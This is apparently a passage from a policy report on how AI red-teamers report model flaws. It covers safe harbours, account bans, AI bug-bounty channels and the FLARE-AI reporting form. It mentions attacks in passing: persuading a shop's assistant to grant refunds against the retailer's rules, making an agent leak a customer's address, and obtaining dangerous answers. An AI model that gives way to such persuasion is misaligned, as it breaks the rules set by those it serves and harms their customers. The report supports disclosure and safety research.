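Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. A company could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give each organisation its own access keys, so that it could trace misuse to the organisation responsible. Meta already had a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. Alternatively, the company could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers.

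Advance approval would make account bans less likely, but it favours people with institutional connections and could exclude freelance testers. Anyone can appeal against a ban, and the reviewer can consider what the person did afterwards. A researcher would have reported the flaw and kept it confidential, whereas a thief would probably have kept the refund. But a researcher may be locked out for weeks during an appeal, and the process comes too late if an attacker has already obtained dangerous information, as GAO's investigators did before any account was suspended.

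Whether testers should need approval in advance or only a review of their conduct afterwards depends on which of the assistant's limits they are testing. Advance approval has clear advantages for tests involving weapons, where one harmful answer may be enough to cause serious harm. A shop can usually recover from a few mistaken refunds, so a later review should be sufficient for tests of refund limits.

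### What companies had adopted by 2026

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues still considered the scope somewhat ambiguous.

HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty and flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, took the largest step towards a common standard. HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and safety bypasses, including the kinds of failure that earlier promises to security researchers often left out.

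Under HackerOne's guidance, an organisation also should not decide alone whether research was done in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the organisation and the researchers disagree, they should look to established practice. These principles would have been useful when Eurostar suggested that researchers' persistence looked like blackmail.

HackerOne defines its new safe harbour as protection from legal action and doesn't promise that testers will keep their accounts, so it resembles only the first half of the 2024 proposal. Adopting it also doesn't change what a programme covers, so a retailer could display the safe-harbour badge while its programme included the website and excluded the chatbot.

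HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies must opt in to the version for AI research. It is unclear how many have. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account, or 29 percent, had adopted the older version. This count is unverified, comes from a little-known source and doesn't measure protection for AI research. If it is roughly right, adoption of the AI version could be slow.

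Companies outside that 29 percent may still protect testers in their own words. GitHub, for example, promises not to take legal action against testers, or report them to the police, if they break its policy by accident or in good faith. This promise is part of its bug bounty for security flaws, so a tester studying an assistant's bad advice could not be sure it applied.

A retailer's permission to attack its assistant doesn't bind the model's developer, which could still treat the messages as a breach of its usage policy and restrict the account the assistant runs on. The tester and the retailer would both be safer if the developer also agreed to the test.

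### What bug bounties accept

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including four channels run by AI developers.

| Channel | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Allowed | Allowed |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | Not allowed | Allowed |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | Not allowed | Allowed |
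| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | Not allowed | Not provided for |

In security research, a vulnerability usually means a weakness that an attacker could use. Only some behavioural failures fit that definition. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts only three in its reward programme, while reports of forbidden content go elsewhere. A tester who makes an agent leak a customer's address may therefore have a valid report, while one who makes it produce hateful text may have to use another form. OpenAI's reporting channels can also overlap, so testers have to work out which one to use.

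When a customer persuades a retailer's assistant to grant a refund against the retailer's rules, it is hard to say whether the developer's software has a flaw. The software may have worked as designed, and the assistant broke a rule set by the retailer. The developer could reasonably reply that the retailer should have put a limit in its payment system. But if the same persuasion works on hundreds of retailers' assistants, only the developer can reduce the problem in all of them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a flaw as anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy.

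The table suggests that major bounties don't forbid publication altogether, though they may require testers to wait. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when rival models could have the same weakness. The public therefore learns of most flaws only if testers publish their own findings.

In discussions with the project's team, many researchers were unaware of these channels, particularly the ones OpenAI and Anthropic offer. Some flaws end up on social media, occasionally in enough detail to help an attacker, because the people who found them didn't know where else to report them.

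### Reporting one flaw to several companies

In ordinary software security, a coordination centre can warn every company affected by a flaw. The 2025 proposal *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* would bring similar practices to AI, and HackerOne lists it among the recommendations its AI safe harbour follows. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes a possible system in which testers fill in a standard report and tag the models and harms involved, and companies and agencies subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

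FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this system. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Testers first state on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form doesn't accept the report, because sending the evidence might itself be illegal, and the tester gets guidance on whom to contact.

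For other flaws, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporting the same flaw separately to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's bounty would require filling in 17 or 18 required fields on three forms. FLARE-AI can send one report to the developers, security agencies and incident databases the tester selects. The tester can also download the report and send it privately.

A short form may not give companies what they need to fix a flaw. Developers told the form's designers that they need to know the exact version of the model and whether the tester reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. The route of access is essential for a shop's chatbot, where the fault might lie with the shop's instructions, the platform or the model. The optional questions collect more of this information, but hurried testers may skip them.

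Longpre, Zhu and colleagues tried early versions of the reporting system with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. The trials helped remove confusing terms, but they didn't test whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Joining is also voluntary, and some companies may be reluctant to let competitors see reports about their products.

Reporting to more companies can increase a tester's legal exposure. A report that explains how someone bypassed a safeguard may also be evidence that the person broke the company's terms, and every company that receives the report gets that evidence. FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports, which helps, but an anonymous tester may find it harder to answer questions or collect a bounty. Under its rules, GitHub shares the substance of a report with another affected company only after notifying the tester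 and obtaining that company's commitment not to take legal action.
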